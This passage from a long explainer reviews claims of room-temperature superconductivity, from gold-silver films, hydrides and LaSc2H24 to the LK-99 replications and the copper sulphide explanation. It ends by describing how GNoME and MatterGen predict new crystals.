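Less than three weeks later, Skinner (2018), then a physicist at MIT, pointed out that apparent noise repeated in the magnetic data from the main sample, which had a Tc of 236 K. Thapa and Pandey had measured the sample's susceptibility in several magnetic fields. Below about 225 K, two of the curves had the same random-looking scatter, point for point, with one curve shifted down by a constant amount. Above that temperature, the scatter no longer matched. Noise from separate measurements should not repeat, and Skinner knew of no precedent or obvious explanation.

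*A plausible explanation of the repeated "noise" pattern in the data* (2018) proposes that the scatter was a real signal, caused by vibrations in the nanoparticles that switch on one by one as the temperature changes, so that each scan would trace the same bumps. The Bangalore group gave a similar explanation in a longer version of its preprint, *Coexistence of Diamagnetism and Vanishingly Small Electrical Resistance at Ambient Temperature* (2018). The group found no fault in its measurements or processing. It noted that the pattern was about 10,000 times larger than the instrument's noise and occurred only below the transition, and suggested that the pellets were responding mechanically to temperature. A real signal should come back when somebody repeats the scan. Similar patterns did recur in other pellets, but the group could not reproduce the original match with the same precision. The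 repeated noise is a good reason to distrust those curves, but it does not establish how they came about, so it would be wrong to list this case with Schön's.

Pekker and Levy (2018) offer an ordinary explanation for the resistance in *A comment on percolation and signatures of superconductivity in Au/Ag nanostructures*. They argue that the results are consistent with a percolation transition, in which scattered metal particles link up into a continuous path. Silver expands about twice as much as glass when it warms, and gold about one and a half times as much, so a temperature change could make or break such a path across a film on a glass slide. Bulk gold is also weakly diamagnetic.

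In June 2019 a separate group reported zero resistance in gold–silver films near room temperature. Yuan and colleagues list the material among six in which careful experimenters have measured zero resistance but nobody has established superconductivity. They suspect that the voltage contacts were cut off from the current, as happened in their own niobium selenide samples.

Some of the other materials on their list have survived in this state for years:

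- Since 1990 one researcher, Djurek, has reported zero resistance at up to 356 K in a mixture of a silver–lead oxide and copper oxide. The mixture consists of metallic particles in an insulating powder, which is just what a false zero requires.
- Since 2020 another, Zen, has reported a Tc near 290 K in niobium sheets with a regular pattern of holes, meant to change how the metal vibrates. Seven of 18 samples have shown the effect. Zen revised the claim in May 2026, and also reports a weak magnetic signal and trapped flux at 300 K.
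- In very thin films of calcium ruthenate, a Japanese team found zero resistance below about 96 K. A magnetic field did not suppress the transition, and it increased the current that the films could carry. In an ordinary superconductor it would do the opposite.

Most of Kitazawa's "unidentified superconducting objects" appeared once and then disappeared. These materials are harder to dismiss because the signal recurs, but a fault in how a sample conducts can be reproducible too. Yuan and colleagues have demonstrated the false zero resistance only in their own samples. For the other samples, it is a plausible guess until somebody measures the resistance between each pair of contacts.

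### Surprising claims that held

The cuprates were at least as surprising as any of these. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity at around 30 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. The record then stood at 23 K, and most physicists were searching among metals rather than ceramics. The first paper had resistance data but no Meissner effect, and its title called the superconductivity only "possible". Before the end of the year, a Tokyo group that included Kitazawa and another group in Houston had confirmed it. In early 1987 researchers in Houston and Alabama replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K. Other laboratories, which needed only a furnace and the right powders to try it, repeated the result within weeks.

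Theorists calculated in 2014 that hydrogen sulphide might superconduct under high pressure. That December, Eremets's group in Mainz reported a Tc of 190 K, which it raised to 203 K in a 2015 *Nature* paper. The best cuprate had reached 164 K under pressure. The group had observed zero resistance and a Tc that fell in a magnetic field. It had also replaced the hydrogen with deuterium, which is chemically the same but twice as heavy. This lowered the Tc, as it should in a conventional superconductor. Eremets later said that *Science* and *Nature* still rejected the paper until the group added magnetic measurements.

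A Chinese group published its own magnetic evidence for the sulphur hydride in 2019, and critics dispute the kink in its measurement. Yuan and colleagues cite a newer attempt by Matsumoto and others, which went up to 192 GPa and found no high-temperature transition. One failure is weak evidence, because the syntheses often fail. Eremets's group has counted about 300 attempts to make high-temperature hydrides, and only about a quarter produced the intended material.

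Two theory groups predicted in 2017 that lanthanum hydride, LaH10, would superconduct near room temperature. Two experimental groups reported results in August 2018, within days of each other. Eremets's group reported 215 K at first and later 250 K, while a group in the United States reported up to 260 K. The American group included Russell Hemley, who had co-written one of the predictions, but Eremets's group had no part in either. Lab Manager's *Scientists Break Record for Highest-Temperature Superconductor* describes the 250 K result as a jump of about 50 degrees over the previous confirmed record. At least three more groups have since found similar behaviour in LaH10 or in alloys based on it.

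### Hirsch's case against the hydrides

Hirsch was right to question Dias's 2020 data, and he also thinks the rest of the hydride evidence is unsound. He answered Boebinger and colleagues in *Hydride superconductivity: here to stay, or to lead astray and soon go away?*, dated 31 December 2024. He wrote that none of those fifteen physicists had worked on hydrides under pressure, and he did not accept the magnetic data that had persuaded them.

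Much of Hirsch's argument concerns one sulphur hydride sample that Eremets's group measured in 2015. Its zero-field-cooled and field-cooled curves separate at about 240 K instead of at its supposed Tc, some 100 degrees lower. In weak fields, a superconductor's magnetic moment should also grow in proportion to the applied field, but by Hirsch's reading of the graphs, a field ten times stronger produced about thirty times the moment.

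Boebinger's group had pointed out that this sample's signal went negative in weak fields even before background subtraction. Hirsch compares that signal with measurements the experimenters published in 2022, in which the raw signal is strongly negative even above 200 K, where the sample should no longer superconduct. The pressure cell must therefore be able to produce a negative signal by itself. He adds that nobody has reported a control run with the same cell under the same conditions but no superconductor inside.

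Hirsch also accuses the experimenters of manipulating the 2022 data. They had explained in a published correction that they obtained some of the curves by several linear transformations, which rescaled and shifted the measured values. In *Can linear transformations bend a straight line*, Hirsch objects that such steps cannot turn a straight line into a curve. The experimenters stand by their results. The accusation comes from one side of a scientific dispute, whereas the findings against Schön and Dias came from formal inquiries.

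Several pieces of evidence for superconductivity in the hydrides, including the isotope effect and trapped magnetic fields, do not depend on those curves. Song and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment on cerium hydride, in which researchers built tiny magnetic sensors into the diamond and detected the sample expelling the magnetic field at pressures up to about 140 GPa. The sensors sit right next to the sample, so the signal from the rest of the cell matters much less. Hirsch lists this experiment among "one-shot" results that nobody has reproduced. That description better fits another result on his list, a 2022 claim of hydride superconductivity above 550 K.

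Yuan and colleagues also point out that one team, using nuclear magnetic resonance to detect hydrogen directly, found that its lanthanum hydride lost hydrogen over several weeks until it was close to LaH3, which is not known to superconduct. Yet samples with very different hydrogen contents all lost their resistance at nearly the same temperature, about 80 K. A thin remaining path of the original hydride could explain this, as could a false reading of zero resistance. Other experimenters have since reported X-ray and resistance data indicating that superhydrides remain stable at the pressures where they form.

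The argument is also about theory. Conventional theory predicted superconductivity in the hydrides, but Hirsch has long argued that this theory is wrong for all superconductors and has proposed a rival. He says his opponents want the hydride results to be real because the conventional theory needs a success, but he has an equally large stake in the results being false.

His demand for control runs and raw data is reasonable, and experimenters could easily meet it. But to explain away the hydride results, he has to assume separate faults in resistance, isotope and magnetic measurements, in several laboratories, at roughly the temperatures theorists had predicted. Most specialists do not find that credible. The German Physical Society's programme for its 2026 meeting (DPG, *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Hydride Materials at High Pressures*, 2026) describes superconductivity up to 250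 K in hydrides as "discovered and confirmed".

### The 298 K claim

The most important claim since 2024 is for lanthanum–scandium hydride, LaSc2H24. Song and colleagues saw the resistance fall abruptly in four cells, at 283, 295, 295 and 298 K, under pressures of 245 to 262 GPa. It reached zero in two of the cells, and in one of those a 9-tesla field lowered the transition temperature by about 11 K. The team checked that all four electrodes still conducted, which directly addresses the suspicion of a false zero.

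The data also contain some anomalies. In the first measurements of the two samples that reached zero resistance, the transitions began at only 271 and 272 K; later measurements gave the higher figures. At 195 GPa, one measurement gave a negative resistance between 230 and 277 K, which is physically impossible. The team attributed this to a circuit fault after part of the sample decomposed. Yuan and colleagues also report that the resistance above the transition ranges from 0.05 to 200 ohms across the published data, a spread similar to that in LaH10.

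The material is very hard to make. About ten attempts between 200 and 250 GPa gave nothing better than ordinary LaH10. Guangtao Liu, a member of the team, told Physics World that most of the experiments had failed and that the work had damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds. Lanthanum and scandium do not mix well when melted together, so the team eventually deposited the two metals as a film to get the right proportions.

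In May 2026 another group reported a failed attempt to reproduce the result. In *Stability Analysis of Superconductivity in P6/mmm-LaSc2H24 and its Experimental Reproducibility*, Semenok, Troyan and colleagues (2026) started from a lanthanum–scandium alloy, worked at 250 to 280 GPa, and found no trace of superconductivity between 245 and 300 K. The group had relevant experience, as Semenok, Zhou, Struzhkin and co-workers (2024) had already made other lanthanum–scandium hydrides at up to 220 GPa, one of which showed a drop in resistance at 274 K. They were also open to the idea, since some of them had contributed to *Stability and Superconductivity of Ternary Polyhydrides* (2025), which names LaSc2H24 as one of the most promising compounds of its kind.

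The group never obtained LaSc2H24, so its result does not rule out superconductivity in the compound. The group suggests that depositing the two metals together may be the key step in making it. Its calculations support a Tc above 300 K at 300 GPa, though they place the compound at the very edge of stability. They also show that a method used in many such predictions gives a Tc that depends strongly on an arbitrary smoothing setting, so agreement between a measured and a calculated Tc can be weaker evidence than it seems.

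*Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24*, a later paper by the team behind the claim, explains why scandium should raise the Tc. It takes the experimental result as given and adds no measurements. As of December 2026, all the evidence for the 298 K claim comes from one laboratory's samples.

### How soon other laboratories agreed

| Claim | Announced | What other laboratories found | Standing in December 2026 |
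|---|---|---|---|
| First cuprate, about 30 K | 1986 | Confirmed within months | accepted |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 93 K | 1987 | Confirmed within weeks | accepted |
| Schön's organic superconductors, up to 117 K | 2001 | No confirmation | misconduct |
| Sulphur hydride, 203 K | 2014–15 | Magnetic evidence published in 2019; a later failure | widely accepted, with dissenters |
| Gold–silver nanostructures, 145 K to above 400 K | 2018 | Zero resistance in 2019, no proof of superconductivity | unresolved |
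| Lanthanum hydride, about 250 K | 2018 | Two groups within days, at least three more since | widely accepted, with dissenters |
| Carbonaceous sulphur hydride, 288 K | 2020 | No confirmation | retracted in 2022 |
| Nitrogen-doped lutetium hydride, 294 K | 2023 | Failures within weeks | retracted in 2023 |
| Lanthanum–scandium hydride, 298 K | 2025 | One failed attempt to make it, in 2026 | unconfirmed |

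Confirmation should take longer when the experiment is harder. Hundreds of laboratories could bake a cuprate, and many could squeeze lutetium hydride to 1 GPa, so both claims were settled quickly. Few can reach 260 GPa, heat a sample a hundredth of a millimetre across and keep four electrodes attached to it. Fourteen months without a confirmation is therefore only mildly discouraging for LaSc2H24, though it would count heavily against a ceramic said to superconduct on a laboratory bench.

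## LK-99: the claim, the replications and the explanation

LK-99 is a ceramic made from cheap ingredients, and the hottest step needs only a laboratory furnace, so dozens of groups could try to make it. By mid-August 2023, less than four weeks after the announcement, most specialists had concluded that it does not superconduct. Many of the odd readings were real, but they came mainly from copper sulphide, an impurity whose electrical behaviour had been described in the physics literature by 1951.

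### From 1999 to two rival preprints

LK-99 is named after the initials of Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim and the year they began working on it at Korea University, 1999. They had worked there with Tong-Seek Chair, who started the search for a one-dimensional superconductor that would work above room temperature. In such a material, electrons would travel along chains of atoms. Lee and Kim followed Chair's idea and found LK-99 by mixing and baking powders, without the help of AI.

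In 2008 they founded the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a company in Seoul. Lee has said that *Nature* rejected a first paper in 2020. The pair applied for a patent that year, and a second application followed in 2021. In spring 2023 they and four colleagues published their findings in a Korean-language journal of crystal growth, but few people noticed.

On 22 July 2023 Young-Wan Kwon, the company's former chief technology officer, posted a preprint with Lee, Kim and himself as authors. About two hours later Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, posted another with six authors, not including Kwon. Lee told the Yonhap news agency that Kwon had acted without the other authors' permission, and Hyun-Tak Kim told New Scientist that Kwon's version contained "many defects". The dispute helps explain why the evidence was so unfinished when it was released. Lee called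 the preprints incomplete.

### What the team had measured

The six-author preprint by Lee and colleagues gives the fuller account. The resistivity of their second sample dropped abruptly below 104.8 °C (378 K). Below about 60 °C the meter recorded only noise, which they took to be zero resistivity. Between 60 and 90 °C the resistivity rose steadily with temperature, which they interpreted as superconductivity gradually breaking down.

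The figure of 400 K came from another test. The team passed a growing current through its first sample and looked for the sudden jump in voltage that occurs when a current destroys superconductivity. After heat treatment, the sample still showed the jump at 127 °C (400 K), the highest temperature the apparatus could reach, so the team inferred that the critical temperature was higher.

The magnetic evidence was stranger. At room temperature the second sample had a susceptibility of −0.12 in the units the team used (emu per gram), about 5,450 times that of graphite. Lee and colleagues argued that only a superconductor could account for such a ratio. But with a density of about 6.7 grams per cubic centimetre, the reported value converts to

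−0.12 × 6.7 × 4π ≈ −10 in SI units,

ten times the response of a perfect superconductor, which is already the maximum. A sample's shape can inflate such a reading, but *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, by a group at the University of Houston, calls this one unphysically large. The third sample, which the team made from purer ingredients, gave a signal 240 times weaker.

The preprint fell short on the standard tests. It gave no upper limit on resistivity that readers could compare with an ordinary metal's, no heat capacity data, and no comparison of cooling and warming curves. One edge of the levitating piece stayed on the magnet. Lee and colleagues found that the voltage jump moved to lower currents when they applied a magnetic field, but they acknowledged that the current was also heating the sample, which weakens this evidence.

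The LK-99 team also offered a theory, based on earlier work by Hyun-Tak Kim. Copper atoms are smaller than the lead atoms they replace, so the crystal should contract, and the team thought this contraction strengthened the repulsion between electrons and produced superconductivity along chains of copper and oxygen. *The crystal structure of Pb10(PO4)6O revisited* (2023) disputes even the slight contraction the team measured. Another published structure of the copper-free mineral has a volume of 618.5 cubic ångströms, smaller than LK-99's 623.2, so by that comparison the copper did not shrink the crystal.

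### A recipe that makes copper sulphide

The recipe has three steps:

1. Heat lead oxide and lead sulphate at 725 °C for 24 hours to make lanarkite, Pb2(SO4)O.
2. Heat copper and phosphorus at 550 °C for 48 hours to make copper phosphide, Cu3P.
3. Grind the two products together, seal them in an evacuated quartz tube, and heat them at 925 °C for 5 to 20 hours.

Lanarkite contains sulphur and LK-99 does not. Lee and colleagues wrote that the sulphur evaporated, but vapour cannot leave a sealed tube, and this tube also contained plenty of hot copper, which reacts readily with sulphur. The preprints gave no balanced equation for the last step. One that does balance is

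5 Pb2(SO4)O + 6 Cu3P → Pb9Cu(PO4)6O + 5 Cu2S + Pb + 7 Cu.

The recipe produces five formula units of copper sulphide for every one of LK-99. By weight, the product would be about 63 per cent LK-99, 20 per cent copper sulphide and 16 per cent metallic copper and lead. The real proportions depend on details that the recipe hardly controls, so two laboratories could easily follow it and test very different mixtures. Zhu and colleagues, at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, made one batch with about 5 per cent copper sulphide and another with about 70 per cent. The batches differed in whether the lanarkite had been heated in air or in a vacuum.

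The Korean team's own diffraction pattern contained copper sulphide peaks, so the impurity was visible from the start.

### How the impurity produces the readings

Above its transition temperature, copper sulphide is superionic, meaning its copper ions move through a fixed framework of sulphur almost like a liquid. When it cools below that temperature, the ions settle into regular positions and the resistivity drops sharply. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* credits the chemist Prashant Jain with pointing out that this happens at 104 °C. Lee and colleagues had reported the jump in LK-99's resistivity at 104.8 °C.

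Other measurements put the transition at temperatures up to about 400 K, partly because it depends on whether the sample is warming or cooling. In Zhu's pure copper sulphide, the warming and cooling curves lay 13 K apart. The resistivity of both mixed batches also jumped near 370 K, with a similar gap, but did not reach zero in either. Even after its sharp drop, the pure sulphide's resistivity was about 3,500 times that of copper at room temperature. Zhu and colleagues advised the Korean team to measure its samples during both warming and cooling.

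The best test of this explanation came from Houston, where some of the physicists who later set the 151 K record compared samples with and without the sulphide. Two samples contained it. They made a third without sulphur by forming the lead mineral first and then adding copper. They also tested a pellet of pure copper sulphide. One of the contaminated samples reproduced the resistance drop, the magnetic shift near 400 K and the voltage jump, but not the enormous susceptibility. The pure sulphide showed the same three effects. The sulphide-free sample showed none of them and was an excellent insulator, with a resistivity above 100 billion ohm-centimetres.

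Temperature measurements on the contaminated sample also explained the voltage jump. The rising current warmed the sample, and its resistance rose sharply when the copper sulphide inside went through a phase transition. The 400 K figure was therefore based on a sample that the current was heating.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a failed replication, because a laboratory that fails to see an effect may have made the wrong material. The Houston group saw most of the effects, then made them disappear by removing one ingredient. The comparison also counts against any suspicion that the Korean team invented its resistance data, since the published recipe produces curves of that kind.

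Copper sulphide may not explain all of LK-99's reported behaviour. *Electronic Structure and Vibrational Stability of Copper-substituted Lead Apatite (LK-99)* (2023) mentions a study in which the impurity did not reproduce an unusually large change of resistance in a magnetic field. That would be a puzzle about how an ordinary material conducts, since superconductivity requires much more than sensitivity to magnetic fields.

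### The half-levitating flakes

Copper sulphide does not explain the video. The Houston group did not reproduce the levitation, but Guo and colleagues at Peking University did. They found weak ferromagnetism, which persisted above 350 K, both in their upright flakes and in a larger piece that stayed flat. The magnet attracted the flakes too weakly to lift them from above, so an onlooker could easily mistake an upright flake for one that the magnet was repelling.

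*Ferromagnetic and insulating behavior in both half magnetic levitation and non-levitation LK-99* (2023) reports the same combination in another set of samples. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* found that exposure to oxygen during preparation strongly affected whether ferromagnetic pieces formed. Nobody has firmly identified the magnetic ingredient. Candidates include small clusters of copper atoms in the crystal and traces of iron. Engineers at the American company Varda Space, working with the University of Southern California, found iron in the few of their fragments that responded to a magnet.

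### The main replications

India's National Physical Laboratory was among the first to publish, nine days after the preprints. Its first paper, *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023), confirmed that the recipe produces the intended crystal structure, but the samples neither levitated nor showed strong diamagnetism. The laboratory tried again with better ingredients, and *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) describes a purer sample that was weakly repelled by magnets at 280 K, as most insulators are, and showed no sign of superconductivity. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), by Timokhin, Chen and colleagues in Britain, also reports no superconductivity.

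The only replication that looked encouraging on resistance came from Southeast University in Nanjing, where Hou and colleagues measured apparent zero resistance at 110 K in one small piece from one of four preparations. Its resistance had fallen from about 0.1 ohms at room temperature to about 10 microohms, the limit of the instrument. The group also saw two large jumps in resistance above 250 K, which it suspected the electrical contacts had caused. Even if correct, the zero-resistance result would not have confirmed the Korean claim, because 110 K is nearly 270 degrees below the reported transition.

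Yuan and colleagues doubt the group's later explanation that copper and lead formed a conducting path. They argue that metal particles are unlikely to move and join up in a cold solid, and that badly connected particles would leave a measurable resistance. They suspect disconnected voltage contacts instead. Neither explanation involves superconductivity, and choosing between them would require the original piece.

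The most decisive sample came from the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart. Powder samples always leave room for doubt, because a superconducting component could go undetected among the others or an impurity could mask it. In *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by growing single crystals from ingredients that contained no sulphur. They used focused lamps to melt a small zone between two rods of the starting material and moved the zone along at a millimetre an hour, leaving crystal behind.

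The crystals were transparent with a purple-brown tint, and their resistance exceeded several million ohms at room temperature. Their magnetic susceptibility was about −0.000145, close to that of bismuth. The team saw no superconducting transition between 2 and 800 K.

The copper was unevenly spread through the crystals, but that probably does not explain why they showed no superconductivity. X-ray measurements put the average copper content in the range for which the Korean team had claimed superconductivity, and local values varied widely around it. If some concentration did superconduct, at least a few regions would probably have had it and left a magnetic trace.

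| Laboratory | Sample | Main measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Physical Laboratory, India | Powder, then a purer powder | Magnetisation | No levitation; weakly diamagnetic at 280 K |
| Peking University | Ceramic with copper sulphide | Magnetisation, resistance | Half-levitation from ferromagnetism; semiconducting |
| Institute of Physics, Beijing | Pure copper sulphide and two mixtures | Resistance on cooling and warming | Sharp drop near 370–385 K, never to zero |
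| Southeast University | Small pieces of ceramic | Resistance, magnetisation | Apparent zero at 110 K in one piece; no Meissner effect |
| Max Planck Institute, Stuttgart | Single crystals without sulphur | Magnetisation from 2 to 800 K, resistance | Transparent insulator |
| University of Houston | Ceramics with and without copper sulphide | Resistance, magnetisation, voltage jumps | Anomalies only where the sulphide was present |

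*The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* supports the same conclusion. It reports that using ammonia to dissolve the copper sulphide impurity out of finished samples left a diamagnetic semiconductor.

### What the flat-band calculations showed

Theorists could start from the published crystal structure while experimenters were still making samples. On 31 July 2023 Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted a density functional theory (DFT) calculation of LK-99 that showed flat bands, and within a day other groups posted largely overlapping results that also showed them.

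Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which form ranges called bands. In most metals, an electron's energy changes considerably with its momentum, but in a flat band it barely changes. Electrons in a flat band therefore move slowly, and the forces between them matter more. A flat band also packs many electron states into a narrow energy range. Conventional theory predicts a higher critical temperature when there are more states at the Fermi level, the energy of the electrons that carry current. Griffin found flat bands at that level, which gave people hoping for a superconductor good reason to be interested.

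Griffin had not calculated a critical temperature. Her calculation also took the crystal structure as given, so it could not show whether the Korean samples had that structure, and many materials with flat bands are magnets or insulators. Many readers still took the result as stronger evidence than it was. *The 2023 Development of Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* (2023), a paper about the future of power grids, cited Griffin's work as theoretical support and Hou's 110 K reading as possibly very important evidence. As late as September, the ammonia study described her calculation as the first theoretical proof that LK-99 was feasible.

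The result depended on which of the crystal's two kinds of lead position the copper occupied. The flat bands appeared when copper replaced lead in one, but Griffin's own calculation found copper more stable in the other. *Metallic states in Pb10(PO4)6O induced by the Cu/O-insertions and carrier doping* (2023) puts the energy difference at 0.6 electronvolts, about six times the typical thermal energy at 925 °C. At equilibrium, well under one per cent of the copper should therefore be in the flat-band position. With copper in the more stable position, the calculated material is a semiconductor. The study adds that the flat bands come from isolated copper atoms, whose electrons are too cut off from their surroundings to carry a current. *Structure and lattice excitations of the copper substituted lead oxyapatite Pb9.06(7)Cu0.94(6)(PO3.92(4))6O0.96(3)* (2024) also stresses that such calculations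 depend heavily on the copper's location.

In the Stuttgart crystals, Puphal and colleagues found copper in both positions, at roughly 10 per cent of each, so the energy calculation was a poor guide to where the atoms went. The crystals were insulators even though a good deal of copper sat where the flat-band model required it.

Theorists had a likely reason within days. Liang Si and Karsten Held argued that electrons in such narrow bands repel one another so strongly that each stays on its own copper atom. Ordinary DFT handles this repulsion badly and can predict a metal for a material that is really an insulator. The flat bands that had raised hopes of superconductivity were therefore also a reason to expect no current unless someone added or removed electrons. In *Chemistry of Materials* in 2025, Alexandru Georgescu of Indiana University reported that the flat bands at the Fermi level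 belong to an idealised, highly symmetrical structure that the crystal does not favour. Once the atoms relax into a lower-energy arrangement, his calculations give a transparent insulator, which matches the crystals from Stuttgart.

Theorists published the first density functional theory (DFT) calculations on LK-99 before anyone had a pure crystal to check them against. DFT became useful once they knew which crystal structure to put into it.

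### The team's replies and later positive reports

The Korean team did not accept the refutations. Hyun-Tak Kim offered to help anyone who tried to make LK-99, and said in early August 2023 that good samples repelled magnets thousands of times more strongly than graphite. The Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics set up a verification committee and asked for a sample. The team said it would provide one only after the journal *APL Materials* finished reviewing its paper. *APL Materials* later published the Stuttgart group's refutation.

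Withholding the sample was a poor choice, because an outside laboratory could have tested within days whether the original pieces were special. In March 2024 the team presented a sulphur-containing version of the material, called PCPOSOS, at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Because the formula is different, the earlier replications are less directly relevant, but the old samples also provide no evidence for the new claim.

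Some Chinese groups continued to report hopeful signs. In August 2023, Haixin Chang's team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology had reported a diamagnetic transition above 300 K and a tiny flake that levitated at a steeper angle than the Korean one. The following winter, researchers from several Chinese institutions found that LK-99-type samples absorbed microwaves below 250 K in a way that resembles superconductivity. Rotating a sample in a magnetic field destroyed the signal, which took about two days to recover. A related group described a possible Meissner effect near room temperature. Its sample's magnetisation was negative in a field of 25 oersted, about fifty times the Earth's, but positive at 200 oersted.

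None of these reports showed both zero resistance and a strong Meissner effect in the same sample. The change of sign is also a reason for caution, because one of the ferromagnetic flakes from Peking University behaved in much the same way. A later paper on a sulphur-containing version reported a resistance similar to copper's, as expected of an ordinary metal.

*Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials*, a March 2026 study by Teknowijoyo and colleagues, shows how closely signals like these can resemble superconductivity. The team made four samples in hot water under pressure instead of in a furnace. All four gave separated cooling curves that at first looked like a Meissner effect. When the team varied the frequency of the field applied to one sample, its signal near 27 K shifted by an amount typical of some superconductors. But a stronger field moved the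 signal to higher temperatures, whereas it would move a superconducting transition to lower ones.

X-rays showed that the four samples were 65 to 81 per cent covellite, a copper sulphide (CuS), and a pellet of commercial covellite produced a similar effect. The X-rays detected lead phosphate in only one sample, so the other three "LK-99-family" samples contained no measurable LK-99. The result does not directly explain the Chinese signals, which came from different samples at a much higher temperature, 250 K.

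Teknowijoyo and colleagues accept that copper sulphide explains the 2023 readings. They also mention a magnetic anomaly above room temperature in some of their samples, but decline to interpret it until they have reproducible and consistent data. Yuan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, treat the room-temperature claim as refuted, and no independent laboratory has confirmed it.

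## Lists of predicted crystals, and how many are new materials

Other laboratories could refute LK-99 because the Korean team had published a recipe and measurements. Most of the crystals that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023 have neither. For each one, GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) supplied a formula, the positions of the atoms and a calculated energy. Researchers have since debated whether these crystals differ from known ones and whether anyone could make them.

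### How GNoME works

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a cycle that DeepMind ran six times:

1. Propose crystals. GNoME takes known crystals and swaps some of their elements for others. Older programs usually replaced every atom of an element at once. GNoME can also replace only some of them, so that two elements divide up the positions that one used to fill. This produced more than a billion candidates. A second branch of the search starts from a chemical formula alone.
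2. Estimate their energies. A graph neural network represents a crystal as atoms linked to their near neighbours. Each atom starts with numbers that encode its element. In three to six rounds the network updates these numbers using those of the linked atoms, then combines them into an estimate of the crystal's energy. In the second branch, a network estimates from the formula whether a stable crystal is likely. If so, the program tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.
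3. Check the best candidates with DFT. The calculation first lets the atoms settle into a nearby low-energy arrangement. It takes far longer than the network's estimate, which is why the filtering in the second step matters.
4. Retrain. The DFT energies become new training data, and the newly stable crystals become starting points for further swaps.

The first network was trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a database at Berkeley Lab. Its predicted energies were off by an average of 21 thousandths of an electronvolt (21 meV) per atom, and six rounds of retraining reduced the error to 11 meV. In the main branch, the share of checked candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. In the branch that starts from formulas, it rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent. Both were large gains in efficiency over earlier searches, which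 had managed about 1 per cent. But the 80 per cent measures how often DFT calculations matched the network's predictions, not how often a chemist could make the crystal.

### From 2.2 million crystals to 381,000

A crystal's energy above the hull depends on which competitors the calculation includes. In symbols,

energy above the hull = E − min Σ *f*ᵢEᵢ

where E is the energy per atom of the compound, Eᵢ that of competitor *i*, and *f*ᵢ the share of the atoms that would end up in competitor *i*. The minimum is over all mixtures with the right overall composition. If the compound is not yet on the list of competitors, the result can be negative, which means that it beats everything known so far.

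Suppose elements A and B have energies of zero, and their one known compound, AB, has an energy of −0.60 electronvolts per atom. A program proposes A3B at −0.35, which is 0.05 below the best known alternative, a mixture of AB and pure A at −0.30. It then proposes A2B at −0.50, which is 0.10 below its own best known alternative, at −0.40. Measured against the old list, both are discoveries. But A3B can also decompose into A2B and pure A, which have an average energy of ¾ × −0.50 = −0.375, so A3B is 0.025 above the new hull.

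Of GNoME's 2.2 million predicted crystals, about 381,000 remained on the convex hull, the set of materials predicted not to break down into others, after the new crystals were compared with one another. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 entries that earlier databases had listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect future searches to displace some of theirs.

| Step | Crystals |
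|---|---|
| Candidates from swapping elements | more than 1 billion |
| Stable against earlier lists | 2.2 million |
| Stable against each other as well | about 381,000 |
| Matched by crystals that other people had made | 736 |

The count also depends on the version of DFT. When DeepMind repeated some calculations with a more accurate version, 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, as did 87 per cent of the four-element crystals it tested. The figure for the Materials Project is about 90 per cent, so GNoME's list is only slightly more sensitive to the choice of version than the database it started from.

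DeepMind built its candidates from 2021 copies of crystal databases. Chemists elsewhere went on making crystals, and 736 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimental structures, matched GNoME predictions. These matches are the only experimental evidence in the paper, and they are good evidence that the method can predict real compounds that were not in its source data.

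The 736 matches do not give a success rate, because nobody took a sample of GNoME crystals and tried to make them all. The other 99.8 per cent of the list cannot be counted as failures. Nor can they be assumed to turn out like the 736, since chemists chose those compounds for their own reasons, probably often from families they knew how to make. The chemists had not used GNoME's predictions, so the matches show that the predictions agreed with their results, but not that the list helped anyone.

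Merchant and colleagues also looked at 3,182 formulas that the Materials Project had added since 2021. GNoME had proposed 2,202 of them, and its structure matched the one listed for 91 per cent of those. This check is more systematic, but the Materials Project lists calculated compounds as well as real ones, so it partly compares one calculation with another.

### How MatterGen generates crystals

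GNoME proposes a huge number of crystals and discards nearly all of them. Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) present in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, is meant to produce good candidates directly. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, the software gradually alters known crystals by moving the atoms, distorting the repeating unit and hiding which element each atom is, and a neural network learns to reverse these changes. To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement and applies what the network learned step by step.

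According to *Are diffusion models ready for materials discovery in unexplored chemical space?*, an earlier model called DiffCSP must be given the elements, whereas MatterGen also chooses them. Microsoft trained MatterGen on about 608,000 structures, each with no more than 20 atoms in its repeating unit. Further training on a smaller set of labelled examples can steer it towards a particular property, and 5,000 examples were enough for stiffness. With a budget of 180 DFT calculations, MatterGen found 106 candidates with a calculated bulk modulus (resistance to compression) above 400 GPa, while searching through existing candidates found 40.

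Microsoft counts a crystal as stable if it lies within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull. By that standard, 75 per cent of 1,024 generated structures were stable, but only 3 per cent lay below the hull. All 381,000 crystals in Google DeepMind's GNoME list had to lie on the hull, so the two companies' figures for "stable" materials are not comparable.

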